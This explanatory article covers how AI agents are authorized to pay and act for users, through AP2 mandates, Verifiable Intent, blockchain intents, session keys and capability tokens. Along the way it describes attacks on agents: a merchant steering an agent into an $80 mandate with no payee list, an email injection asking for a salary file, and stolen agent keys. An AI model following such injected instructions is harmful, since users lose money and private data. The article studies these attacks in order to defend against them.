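With S as the total approved so far and x as the new request, the budget rule is S + x ≤ B. The verifier adds x to S after each approval. For a budget of $1,000:

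| Request | Approved so far | Total with this request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Approve |
| $350 | $400 | $750 | Approve |
| $300 | $750 | $1,050 | Refuse |

The refused request leaves S at $750, so the agent can still spend $250. A plain limit of $400 per purchase would have allowed all three requests.

How a verifier counts uses and spending affects what a mandate allows. AP2's recurrence test passes if the maximum number of uses is at least "the current occurrences". If a verifier counts only earlier uses, a mandate for 12 monthly payments allows a 13th. The budget rule adds an amount when the verifier approves it and doesn't provide for subtracting it later, so the $199 sneakers might still count against the budget after the buyer returns them.

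A budget also has to account for payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget*, documentation for the payment company's test service, describes a total split into money spent, money earmarked for scheduled payments, and money left. Without the earmarks, an agent could schedule a payment that exceeds the budget, and the check would not refuse it until the due date, perhaps days later, leaving the payee unpaid.

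These checks assume that one verifier sees every request. Suppose the mandate sets a $1,000 limit but allows two cards from different providers, and each provider keeps its own running total, S. The agent puts $400 and $300 on one card and $350 on the other. The providers count $700 and $350, so both approve everything, and the user has spent $1,050. In the worst case, the agent spends $1,000 on each card, and every further provider with its own total adds another $1,000.

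The same thing can happen inside one company. If two requests for $600 reach two of its servers at the same moment, both may read S as zero and approve. To prevent this, the company has to make reading and updating S a single step that no other request can interrupt.

AP2 says that verifying a budget requires tracking the total, but it doesn't say who keeps the official count. A shop's payment processor can't easily do it, because it doesn't see purchases at shops that use other processors. The simplest arrangement is probably to allow only one card, so that its provider sees every request.

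FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, the documentation for a product that checks agents' payments, says the product records budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them, because that requires keeping information from one request to the next. A user who signed a $1,000 budget would need some other party to enforce it.

### One mandate, two purchases

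A mandate for a single purchase can also lead to a double spend. If the buyer approves two shops for one pair of sneakers, the agent can sign a closed mandate for each shop. Each shop then finds a valid authorization for one pair and ships it, so the buyer pays for two pairs.

AP2 therefore forbids overlapping mandates. After the agent presents a closed mandate, it may not try another purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The agent's software has to keep these receipts where the language model can't alter them.

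This puts the main duty on the party that the mandates are supposed to constrain. To address this, AP2 suggests having ordinary code guard the agent's private key. The model then has to ask that code for a signature, and the code refuses while an earlier attempt is unresolved. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. If an attacker takes over both the agent's software and its key, the user's protection depends on one of these parties having chosen to check for overlaps.

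The rule is also awkward in ordinary use. If the first shop never answers, the agent has no receipt and can't go to the second, and the rule sets no deadline. Read literally, the rule would also block the second instalment of a subscription, because the first one succeeded. Aviv and colleagues give a more careful condition, which lets an open mandate support several purchases only if its recurrence and budget constraints permit reuse and every running total stays within its limit. They also raise their risk score for replay from 6.3 to 6.7 when several sub-agents do the shopping, because they can use one authorization at the same time.

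### The replay study

Agents often resend a request when they get no answer, so replay can happen without an attacker. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied what would happen under version 0.1 of AP2. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a verifier that checked only a mandate's signature and expiry date, which was all they found the specification to require. They then added two further checks:

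- **Single use.** Each mandate contains a nonce, a value that nobody uses twice. The verifier looks for the nonce in a shared register and, if it isn't there, adds it in the same uninterruptible step. If it is there, the verifier refuses the request.
- **Context.** Each mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the scope of the permission. The verifier computes the same hash from the request it has actually received and refuses if the two differ.

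They simulated attackers who repeated a request unchanged and attackers who redirected a mandate to another task or merchant.

| Verifier | Repeated request | Redirected mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed |
| With single use | Stopped | Missed |
| With context | Missed | Stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped |

A single-use check alone fails against a redirected mandate for the same reason that single-use European payment codes do. A context check alone does not catch an exact repeat, because the repeat has the right context. With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack and refused no legitimate requests. At 10,000 requests a second, it took about 3.7 milliseconds per request, including 2.5 milliseconds to check the signature, which any verifier has to do.

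The test's design limits what can be concluded from these clean results. The basic verifier missed every attack because it lacked the relevant checks, and the full one caught them all because the researchers had designed it for these attacks. All the traffic was simulated, and the merchant was a mock-up. The study does establish that a verifier needs both checks and that they add little overhead.

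The low overhead may not carry over to budgets. The register stayed small, at about 12 megabytes, because the verifier refused old mandates and could delete each nonce after a short time (60 seconds in the standard setup). This works for a closed mandate that an agent uses immediately, but a budget may run for months, and the verifier has to store the total throughout. Lan and colleagues also point out that their verifier can't help when someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

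Version 0.2 allows both checks. In AP2's sample data, each closed mandate contains a nonce and names its intended recipient, though the verifier is still responsible for keeping the register.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Card networks have an interest in such records because they handle disputes over who authorized a payment. On 5 March 2026 Mastercard released a format it had developed with Google. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the format would work with AP2 and other protocols. Fourez also said that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the following months.

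Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the published specification, was still a draft numbered 0.1 in April. It arranges the evidence in three signed layers:

| Layer | Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Credential provider | Details of the user and the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | User's device | An exact purchase, or limits plus the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for an exact purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
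| 3 | Agent | The exact purchase the agent chose, with one part for the card network and one for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the public key that verifies the next. A merchant that trusts the credential provider can therefore follow the chain from the provider to the user's device and from there to the agent.

The format has two modes. In immediate mode, the user approves final values, as in "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". The agent only passes the documents along, so there is no layer 3. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits and the agent chooses within them. Mastercard's example is a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse.

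Someone who copies a layer 3 record has about five minutes to use it, but someone who steals the agent's private key can sign new layer 3 records until the user's limits expire, which may be 30 days later. The limits in AP2's sneaker example last for an hour. A price-watching agent needs more than an hour, so some of this extra risk is unavoidable, but 30 days is longer than it needs to buy a racket.

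The constraints are much like AP2's. *Verifiable Intent -- environment.\* Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) lists allowed merchants and line items for shopping, and allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference to the matching mandate for payment. As in AP2, a verifier must reject an open mandate that contains a constraint it doesn't recognize.

Mastercard says that verifiers check the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent makes the purchase. It describes product name, brand, colour and size as "informational context", which verifiers don't enforce. Even if the user's device signed a record that includes "size 9", no verifier will refuse a size 8 because of those words. Presumably the size affects the result only if it has its own product code and the record lists that code.

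### Tokens with limits of their own

In AP2, the mandate contains the limits, and the payment token is based on it. The limits can also go in the token itself, without a signed mandate. Stripe, a payment processor, took this approach in September 2025, when it and OpenAI introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The protocol launched with Stripe's Shared Payment Token, which limits a payment by seller, amount and expiry. For the sneakers, the limits might be Demo Merchant, $200 and one hour.

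This is simpler than a chain of mandates and arguably better for tracking running totals. The company that issues a token sees every attempt to charge it, so there is only one count, and the company can cancel the token at any time. The merchant doesn't have to evaluate a list of constraints.

The three limits don't specify the goods, so if Demo Merchant charged $200 for the wrong pair, the payment company would have nothing to compare the purchase with. A bank that sees a $200 limit also can't tell whether the buyer set it or a compromised agent asked for it. A mandate signed on an independent trusted surface at least shows that somebody approved the figure there. AP2's combination of mandate and token covers more, but it requires more software to work correctly.

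### The worst permitted purchase

Everything inside the limits is authorized. If the buyer approves any purchase up to $200 and the agent picks something useless for $200, the verifier has no grounds to refuse it. According to AP2, however, the constraints keep the worst case "strictly bounded" even if a malicious page steers the agent to a bad product.

The bound is therefore a good measure of how much the user is trusting the agent. In the notation used earlier, it is the largest loss among actions for which C(R, a, h) is true. If a mandate allows n purchases of up to m dollars each, with a budget of B, the agent can spend at most the smaller of n × m and B. What the user gets in return depends on the other constraints.

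| What the user approves | Worst permitted outcome |
| --- | --- |
| The exact cart at $199 | $199 for those sneakers |
| The same sneakers from Demo Merchant, up to $200 | $200 for sneakers that may be cheaper elsewhere |
| Anything from Demo Merchant, up to $200 | $200 for something useless |
| Anything from anyone, up to $200 | $200 to a thief |
| The same, once a month for 12 months | $2,400 to a thief |
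| The same, with a total budget of $1,000 | $1,000 to a thief |

The last figure becomes $2,000 if two verifiers keep separate counts. If the mandate limits spending to $200 a month, the user has several weeks to notice the first theft, but if it allows purchases on demand, a thief could spend the whole budget in minutes.

Users will be tempted to leave some slack, because a tight limit can make an errand fail over a few dollars of postage. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated how a merchant could exploit this. A user asked for one camera at no more than $50. The merchant claimed in its catalogue that the purchase might need headroom up to $80 and that the payee would be decided at checkout. The agent, whose safeguard had become too lenient after a change to its instructions, drafted a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no list of payees. The user assumed the extra $30 was harmless headroom and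 approved the mandate. The merchant then charged $80, which was within the limits.

The screen had accurately shown the task as buying a camera expected to cost $50, but the user had authorized a payment of $80 to anyone. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and make clear when the payee is unrestricted. That seems right, and a wallet could also put the worst permitted outcome at the top of the screen.

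### Beyond payments

An open mandate can cover actions other than purchases, because a verifier can compare any structured request with any list of limits. Several people have proposed formats for doing so. Four of the proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts have no official standing and lapse after six months unless renewed.

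Borthwick and Msebenzi stay close to finance but check the conditions around a transaction instead of the transaction itself. An agent might hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has just halted trading, or to pay from a wallet that no longer has enough money. They propose that the user's mandate specify where to get a signed statement from an outside party, such as "the market is open", and how old that statement may be. The verifier checks the statement before it considers the amount or the payee. This fills a gap but requires trusting another party, since whoever signs the statements can block purchases or let them through. Their current draft dates from 27 August 2026 and expires on 28 February 2027. Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check.

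In *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, Krausz applies the same pattern to factual claims. Before an agent acts on a claim, the verifier works out from signed evidence whether the agent should act or halt. This check could apply to any action.

*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) is the most ambitious of the drafts. A token specifies a class of action and its bounds, and a gate checks each action before it takes effect. The sample token allows an agent to trade US shares on two exchanges during market hours, with no order above $5 million and no position above $50 million. The position limit depends on earlier trades, so it needs a reliable running total, as a budget does. An agent may pass only part of its authority to another agent, and each authorization lasts 512 seconds by default.

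The short lifetime and the check before each action are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Williams developed the latest additions over eight rounds with Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the peer reviewer, and says that two questions still need data from real use. A patent application is pending. The draft gives two expiry dates, 3 and 24 December 2026, and the earlier one has passed.

*JEP Action Mandate Profile (JEP-AMP)* (Wang, 2026) proposes a general mandate for an agent, person or organization to act on someone's behalf. The draft was set to expire on 19 November 2026.

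Outside the IETF, some software projects apply the idea directly to tool calls. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* borrows the terms "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" from AP2's first version. The intent mandate lists the tools an agent may call and sets a spending cap for the task, and the cart mandate lists the calls the agent now proposes. The software refuses the cart unless all its calls are to tools on the approved list. *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for evidence that a user authorized a tool call, makes the recorded time of cancellation a hard cutoff. Many systems instead allow for the few seconds by which computer clocks often disagree.

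## Approving an outcome: intent-based transactions on blockchains

An open mandate caps what an agent can spend, but the user may still get something useless for the money. Some cryptocurrency exchanges use blockchain intents, which also cover what the user receives. A blockchain intent is a signed order that states what the signer gives up, the least they will accept in return, and a deadline. Other parties work out how to get that result, and a program on the blockchain rejects any result below the minimum.

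### Fixing the steps or fixing the result

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Ethereum, one of the largest, also stores programs called smart contracts, which run exactly as written and can hold and move money. Its currency is ether (ETH). USDC, one of many other tokens on Ethereum, is designed to be worth one US dollar.

Suppose someone wants to sell 1 ETH for USDC. In an ordinary transaction, the seller picks a pool, which is a smart contract that holds both currencies and sets the price by a formula, and signs an instruction to trade there. The instruction can include a minimum price, as an intent can, but it differs from an intent because it fixes the route. If another pool offers a better price at that moment, the seller doesn't get it. Other traders can also often see the transaction before it takes effect, which lets them carry out a "sandwich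 attack" by trading in the same direction just before the seller and in the opposite direction just after, so that the seller gets a worse price.

CoW Protocol, the largest exchange of this type, by contrast calls an intent "a signed expression of trading constraints". *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* (Canidio and Henneke, 2024) describes it as a partial transaction that specialized firms called solvers compete to complete. A solver might split the trade among several pools, pay from its own stock of USDC, or match the seller with someone who wants to buy ETH. In September 2025 CoW handled $11.2 billion of trades on Ethereum, while its competitors 1inch Fusion and UniswapX handled $1.8 billion and $650 million.

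### One order, step by step

A CoW order has 12 fields. For a seller who wants at least 3,000 USDC, the most important ones might be:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Sell | 1 ETH (strictly, a token that stands for it) |
| Receive at least | 3,000 USDC |
| Receiver | The seller's own address |
| Valid until | 20 minutes after signing |
| Partial fills | Not allowed |

CoW Protocol's *Flow of an order* and CoW Protocol's *GPv2Settlement*, the documentation of its settlement contract, describe what happens next:

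1. The seller signs the order and sends it to CoW. The seller has also given one of CoW's contracts permission to move the token being sold.
2. CoW's servers put the order into an auction with other users' orders.
3. Solvers propose solutions. Each solution lists the orders it would fill, the prices, and the trades needed to get the tokens.
4. CoW's software picks the solutions that give users the most above their minimums.
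5. The winning solver sends its solution to the settlement contract. The contract checks that the signature belongs to the seller, that the order hasn't expired, that nobody has already filled it, and that the price is at least as good as the signed one.
6. If every check passes, the ETH and the USDC change hands in a single transaction. If any check fails, the whole transaction is undone and the seller still has the ETH.

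The settlement contract is the verifier here, and it is in a stronger position than most verifiers. Solvers never get permission to move users' tokens, as CoW Protocol explains, so they can reach the seller's ETH only through the contract. The contract also records how much of each order solvers have filled. Every fill on a given blockchain passes through the same contract, which prevents the separate counts that two verifiers can keep for a payment budget.

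The arrangement still involves some trust. Solvers can include calls to any other contract in their solutions, and a dishonest solver could use these calls to steal the fees in the settlement contract. CoW therefore requires solvers to be on an approved list and to post a bond. Nobody can alter the settlement contract, but CoW can change the rules for who gets on the list.

The contract also enforces whatever the seller signed, even if the terms harm the seller. If an agent drafts the order with a minimum of 300 USDC instead of 3,000, or puts a thief's address in the receiver field, the signed order is still valid. CoW Protocol's *Core* warns that if both amounts are zero and the order allows partial fills, a solver can execute it repeatedly, collecting the fee from the user each time until the money runs out.

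### Who keeps the other 50 USDC

According to CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules*, the minimum price is the only competition rule that the contract itself enforces. If the market would give 3,050 USDC for the seller's 1 ETH, a solver could therefore obtain that amount, deliver 3,000 and keep 50, and the contract would accept the trade.

The auction makes this difficult. A solver that offers 3,000 loses to one that offers 3,010, which loses to one that offers 3,040. The winner has to deliver what it bid, so if several capable solvers compete, most of the 50 should go to the seller.

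CoW also charges 0.02% of the trade plus half of certain gains, according to CoW Protocol's *Fees*. On an order that solvers could fill immediately, CoW takes half of any improvement over the price it quoted when the seller placed the order. On an order that has to wait for the market to rise, it takes half of everything above the signed minimum. The table assumes that the solver passes on everything it obtains, and ignores network costs.

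| Situation | Half of the gain | 0.02% fee | Seller receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoW quotes 3,050 and the solver obtains 3,050 | 0 | 0.6 | 3,049.4 |
| CoW quotes 3,050 and the solver obtains 3,060 | 5 | 0.6 | 3,054.4 |
| The market is below 3,000 at signing, and a solver later obtains 3,050 | 25 | 0.6 | 3,024.4 |

All three sellers signed the same minimum, and the contract would have accepted 3,000 from any of them.

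CoW pays the winning solver separately. The formula in CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* sets the reward at roughly how much worse the auction's result would have been without that solver, so a difference of 5 USDC gives a reward of 5 USDC. But on Ethereum, the reward can't exceed half of CoW's own fee on the trade, which in the table's first row is about 30 cents. A solver that needs more has to build it into its bid and risk losing the auction.

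UniswapX auctions each order separately. The price starts high and falls towards the signed minimum until a solver accepts. If one solver can obtain 3,050 USDC and its closest rival can obtain 3,045, the first has to accept at about 3,045 or lose the order. If it has no rival, it can wait until the price is close to the minimum of 3,000.

CoW also lets solvers bid on groups of orders, because filling several together can save costs. A group bid might give another trader much more but the ETH seller only 3,020. CoW Protocol's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction* describes a filter that discards a group bid if any order in it would get less than from an available bid on that order alone. Canidio and Henneke, who work for CoW and designed the filter, found that in one version of their model, solvers may have no reason to make serious bids on single orders, which leaves the filter with nothing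 to compare group bids against.

As a backup to competition, CoW requires solvers to match the price available from a standard set of pools. If a solver wins with a bid of 3,001 USDC when those pools would have paid 3,050, the procedure in CoW Protocol's *EBBO violations* has CoW's core team calculate the loss, 49 USDC, and ask the solver to refund it within 72 hours. If the solver refuses, CoW blocks it and holds a vote on taking the money from its bond. Because prices change from second to second, the solver can dispute the calculation by proposing prices from a different moment between the start of the auction and the trade. So code that runs before the money moves protects the first 3,000 USDC, while competition and a refund procedure protect the other 50, much as with a direct debit.

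The seller could rely less on all this by signing a minimum of 3,049. But if the price dips slightly, no solver can fill the order and it expires. The contract never guarantees a sale, and a solver that wins this order but doesn't complete it pays a penalty of at most about 30 cents. A tight minimum makes more sense for CoW's newer "fast-path" orders, which skip the auction in exchange for speed.

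### Prices and competition in practice

The most direct evidence on prices is fairly old. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, studied trades that solvers completed on CoW, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion between August 2023 and February 2024. For each one, they simulated the same trade in a single pool on Uniswap, a large exchange without solvers, and calculated:

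gain = (amount from solver − amount from pool after costs) / (amount from pool after costs)

Solvers on all three exchanges generally did better than Uniswap's older type of pool, V2, on trades between ETH and USDC. The typical gain over the newer type, V3, was close to zero, and only CoW was consistently ahead. Results depended heavily on trade size. CoW's largest trades gained more than 0.2% over V3, while UniswapX trades below about 5 ETH tended to break even or lose, though someone selling 1 ETH would probably have noticed no difference.

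Even these modest gains may be overstated. Many ordinary trading apps split a trade among several pools, but the simulation didn't. The data include only orders that solvers chose to fill, and don't show how long users waited. Solvers also received subsidies, including 16 million of CoW's own tokens a year, which helped them offer better prices.

A few solvers handle most of the volume. In data up to February 2025, Yuminaga and colleagues found that the top solver on CoW had 25% of the volume and the next five had about 10% each. On 1inch Fusion the top three had 80%, and on UniswapX two firms had more than 90%.

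Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, studied CoW from March 2025 to March 2026. On 8 December 2025, CoW tied its maximum reward for solvers to its fee income, which made large orders more rewarding to win. Zhang compared market concentration before and after the change, measured as the sum of the squares of the solvers' market shares. The sum is 1 if one solver wins everything and 0.25 if four solvers have equal shares.

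| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoW: top solver's share | 29.6% | 39.5% |
| CoW: concentration | 0.176 | 0.241 |
| UniswapX: concentration | 0.365 | 0.522 |

CoW went from the equivalent of nearly six equal-sized solvers to about four, and UniswapX from nearly three to about two. UniswapX hadn't changed its rules, and its main shift came about three weeks later. CoW's sudden rise in concentration almost disappears if one solver, Rizzolver, is excluded.

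Zhang puts more weight on how the change in concentration varied with order size. Concentration fell for orders below $10,000 and rose for larger ones. When Zhang left out Rizzolver, concentration still fell for orders below $10,000, but it stayed flat for those between $10,000 and $100,000 and rose only for those above $100,000. The reform may therefore have increased competition for an order like the one in the example. The evidence isn't very strong, because there were only four size groups, which could line up in perfect order by chance one time in 24.

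Zhang detected no change in the prices users got, though the method could have missed a change smaller than about 0.07%, or $2 on this order. About 22 solvers stayed active on CoW throughout, and a solver that rarely wins can still force the winner to bid well.

### Orders across blockchains

Suppose the seller has ETH on Ethereum but wants the USDC on Base, a separate blockchain. A contract on Ethereum can't read balances on Base. Typically, a solver pays the seller on Base from its own funds, and the contract on Ethereum releases the ETH to the solver after receiving proof of the payment.

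ERC-7683 is a proposed standard for such orders. The original version, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7683* (April 2024), defined a common order format that included the blockchain where the order starts, a number to prevent replay, a deadline for starting the trade and another for delivery. Everything else, including the tokens and amounts, could go in a free-form field.

*ERC-7683 Redux*, a proposal from a group that included the original authors, conceded that this version "hasn't gained much adoption". Exchanges filled the free-form field differently, so solvers still had to write separate software for each exchange. The current draft, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-7683*, drops the common order format. Instead, each exchange publishes a contract called a resolver, which translates its orders into a standard set of instructions. These specify the steps the solver must take,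 the values it must fill in, the payment it will receive and the assumptions it must check for itself. The change will take time to spread. The documentation of Across, an exchange whose developers helped write the standard, still uses a function from the earlier version.

Users benefit indirectly, because more solvers can bid on their orders. But the standard doesn't cover what the user signs, and it explicitly doesn't guarantee the security of the system that settles the order. The signed minimum therefore protects the seller only if the Ethereum contract rejects false proofs of payment. If the contract accepts a false proof that 3,000 USDC arrived on Base, it releases the seller's ETH and the seller gets nothing in return.

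### Permission to act repeatedly

An intent normally covers one trade. For repeated actions, a wallet (the software that holds a user's keys) can authorize a session key, which the crypto company Eco describes as a separate key that lets an app or agent act on the user's account within limits, without asking each time.

The draft standard *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an app asks for such a permission. The request names the account that will act, the type of permission, and rules such as an expiry time. The wallet displays the request, and the user accepts or refuses. If the app allows it, the wallet may also adjust the limit to suit the user, which is better than a choice between yes and no. The app then gets a reference to the permission, which it presents with each transaction. Users can revoke the permission later.

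In the draft's sample code, an app asks for an allowance of 1 ETH for one hour and then uses half of it. *ERC-7715 permissions*, documentation from the wallet MetaMask, describes an app that may spend 10 USDC a day on ETH for a month. If the app is malicious, the user can lose about 300 USDC.

These permissions work differently from an intent. An allowance limits what leaves the account, but the sample code doesn't specify who may receive the 1 ETH or what must come back. An agent could stay within its 10 USDC a day and still get a terrible price. The user could add a minimum amount of ETH per purchase, but a minimum that is sensible on the first day may be useless by the end of the month. The contract would need a trusted source of prices to adjust the minimum with the market.

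Enforcement also varies. ERC-7715 standardizes the request but leaves each wallet to enforce the limits. Isailovic and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust their wallet's software, and that a malicious app could trick them into granting broad permissions.

Some wallets already offer this. MetaMask's *Wallet Client actions reference* calls the feature "Advanced Permissions" and describes it as available to users of the browser extension. *Request Execution Permissions*, from the wallet TokenPocket, lists agents alongside apps as software that can request permissions. Agents can therefore use these permissions, but the documents don't show whether many do.

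### What a contract can measure

For the sale of 1 ETH, C(R, a, h) is true if the signature is valid, the deadline hasn't passed, h contains no earlier fill, and the seller receives at least 3,000 USDC. The contract can read all of this from the ledger or calculate it. USDC tokens are also interchangeable, so the seller only needs to know how many arrive.

Even in currency trading, CoW's contract cannot judge whether 3,000 USDC was a fair price, so CoW needs a list of standard pools, an agreed moment for the comparison and sometimes a vote.

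Suppose a user signs an intent to pay at most 600 USDC for three nights at "a good hotel" in Lisbon. A contract can check the payment and the deadline, and it can check the dates if the hotel signs a confirmation. But nothing on the ledger shows whether the hotel is good. The user could instead require a guest rating of at least 8.5 out of 10, which a review site could supply in signed form, as in Borthwick and Msebenzi's proposal for statements from outside parties. The contract would then check that the site had signed a high enough rating, so a highly rated hotel next to a building site would still pass.

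An auction could make the result worse. A solver that books the noisiest room in the cheapest hotel rated 8.5 has the lowest costs, so it can make the lowest offer and win. Competition helps a seller of ETH, who cares only about the amount received, but here it rewards solvers for skimping on anything the order leaves out. The user could add conditions, such as a quiet room or a minimum number of recent reviews, but each condition needs another trusted source of data and leaves fewer solvers able to bid.

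The contract could instead hold the money until the guest confirms that the stay was good, but then a guest could stay for free by refusing to confirm. For hotels, it is probably better for the agent to suggest a few hotels and let the user approve one exact booking.

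## Permissions that limit what the agent is able to do

With all the records described so far, the agent can attempt any action, and a verifier has to refuse those that don't match the record. Another approach is to limit what the agent is able to do. If an agent can access only one folder, a malicious web page can't get it to delete files in another.

### Capabilities and access lists

Most computers control access with lists. An access list belongs to a resource, such as a file, and names the users who may read or change it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks which user is running the program and looks for that user on the list. A capability works without a list, because the token itself both names the resource and grants the right to use it. The system doesn't need to know who is presenting it, just as a lock opens for anyone with the key. (CaMeL, a defence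 against prompt injection, uses the word for something else, namely labels on pieces of data.)

In *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may not trust each other, Miller (2006) traces the capability model to a design that Dennis and Van Horn presented in 1965. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities, which the operating system protects. A program refers to the entries by number, so it can use what is on its list but can't forge a new entry.

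Access lists and capabilities can record the same rights, but they differ in how programs use them. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) describe a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell contains that user's rights to that file. An access list is a column of the table, and a list of capabilities is a row. The table doesn't show how programs use these rights. With access lists, a program gives a file's name, and the system separately decides whether the program may open it. Naming a file and having the right to use it are the same thing in a capability system. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved formally that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

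Access lists are also coarse in practice. Because someone has to keep them up to date, they usually name people's accounts rather than individual running programs, so a program gets all the rights of whoever starts it. Miller's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in a window, respond to the player and save a score, but could also delete any file the player can delete or search the player's e-mail for something to sell. An agent that runs under its user's account has the same excess rights, and unlike Solitaire, it often reads text from strangers.

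### The confused deputy

Access lists can fail even when every entry is correct. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s.

Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could also name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler used another file, called STAT, in the directory SYSX, to record statistics about how customers used the programming language. To let it write to STAT, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

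SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it open BILL, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it served two masters. It had some authority from the company and some from the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. The obvious repairs all had problems:

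- The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people could legitimately write there, and the directory didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code.
- It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.
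- It could state, for each file, whose authority it was using. Tymshare built this, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

A more precise access list doesn't solve the problem either. If the compiler could write only to STAT, BILL would be safe, but a customer could still name STAT and overwrite the statistics.

In a capability system, the company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The compiler writes the statistics with the company's capability and the debugging information with the customer's. The compiler doesn't have to check anything, because the customer has no capability for BILL and so can't pass one on.

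An AI agent is a deputy too, since it acts with its user's rights and reads other people's instructions. Suppose an e-mail from a stranger tells the agent to attach "salaries.xlsx" to its reply. The attack may work if the agent can open any of the user's files by name. But if the user gave it a capability only for the file the reply needs, the agent can't use the name to open the spreadsheet.

The remedy is weaker here than it was for the compiler, though, because a language model may not reliably use each capability for its intended purpose, as the compiler's code did. If the model's task requires both the salary file and outgoing mail, an attacker may still get it to email the file.

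### Least authority and narrowing

Least authority is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Which permissions it needs depends on the program's design. Miller compares two Unix commands that both copy foo.txt to bar.txt. With "cp foo.txt bar.txt", cp receives two file names, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command shell opens the two files and passes them to cat, which needs no other access to the user's files. Unix runs both programs with all the user's rights, although only cat could work without them.

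Agents often hand part of a task to other agents, and should then hand over only part of their authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes its rule for this from capability theory, where the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one from it but never a stronger one.

Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*, enforce this rule with very little machinery. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key, or work back from the string to the key. A service with a secret key K issues a token with the identifier id and the signature

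s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, called a caveat. The old signature becomes the key for the new one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

Here is how a user's software might narrow a token for a file store at 2 p.m., before giving it to an agent:

| Step | Signature |
| --- | --- |
| The service issues a token for all the user's files | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Only one folder | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = reports") |
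| Only reading | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") |
| Only for an hour | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 3 p.m.") |

The agent gets id, the text of the three caveats, and s₃, but not K or the earlier signatures. When the agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and confirms that it ends in s₃. It then checks the request against every caveat.

Suppose the agent tries to keep reading at 4 p.m. by deleting the last caveat. The shortened token is valid only with the signature s₂, which the agent doesn't have and can't work out from s₃. Changing "3 p.m." to "5 p.m." fails too, because the agent would need s₂ to compute the new signature. The agent can add a fourth caveat, since s₃ is the key for the next step, but this can only restrict the token further. Even a caveat like "folder = everything" wouldn't widen the agent's access, because all the caveats must hold at once.

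This protection works only against someone who receives the token after it has been narrowed. An agent that once held s₀ can go back to it and ignore every later caveat, so the user's software has to narrow the token before the agent receives it.

Macaroons suit groups of agents because an agent can add a caveat without contacting the service. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a coordinating agent restricts its macaroon to project data before passing it to a manager agent. With an ordinary token, the agents that handle projects would also inherit access to personnel data.

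The main drawback is that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Checking requires K, and anyone with K can create tokens without caveats. As *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, points out, services that share K can forge tokens for one another. Tokens with public-key signatures avoid this, but *CAPMAS* rejects them as too slow and bulky for frequent messages between agents. That seems too cautious for most uses, because the language model takes far longer than the cryptography. In a test of *AIP* with several agents, its tokens accounted for 0.086% of the total delay.

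### When a capability and a mandate amount to the same thing

A capability makes an action possible, and a verifier checks the action against a mandate. Let P be the set of actions that an agent's capabilities make possible, and M the set of actions for which C(R, a, h) is true. The agent can do only what is in both sets if the verifier covers every path, but if the verifier misses one, the agent can do anything in P that the path allows. For example, an agent with a $200 mandate and the user's card number could spend more than $200 through a path the verifier doesn't cover.

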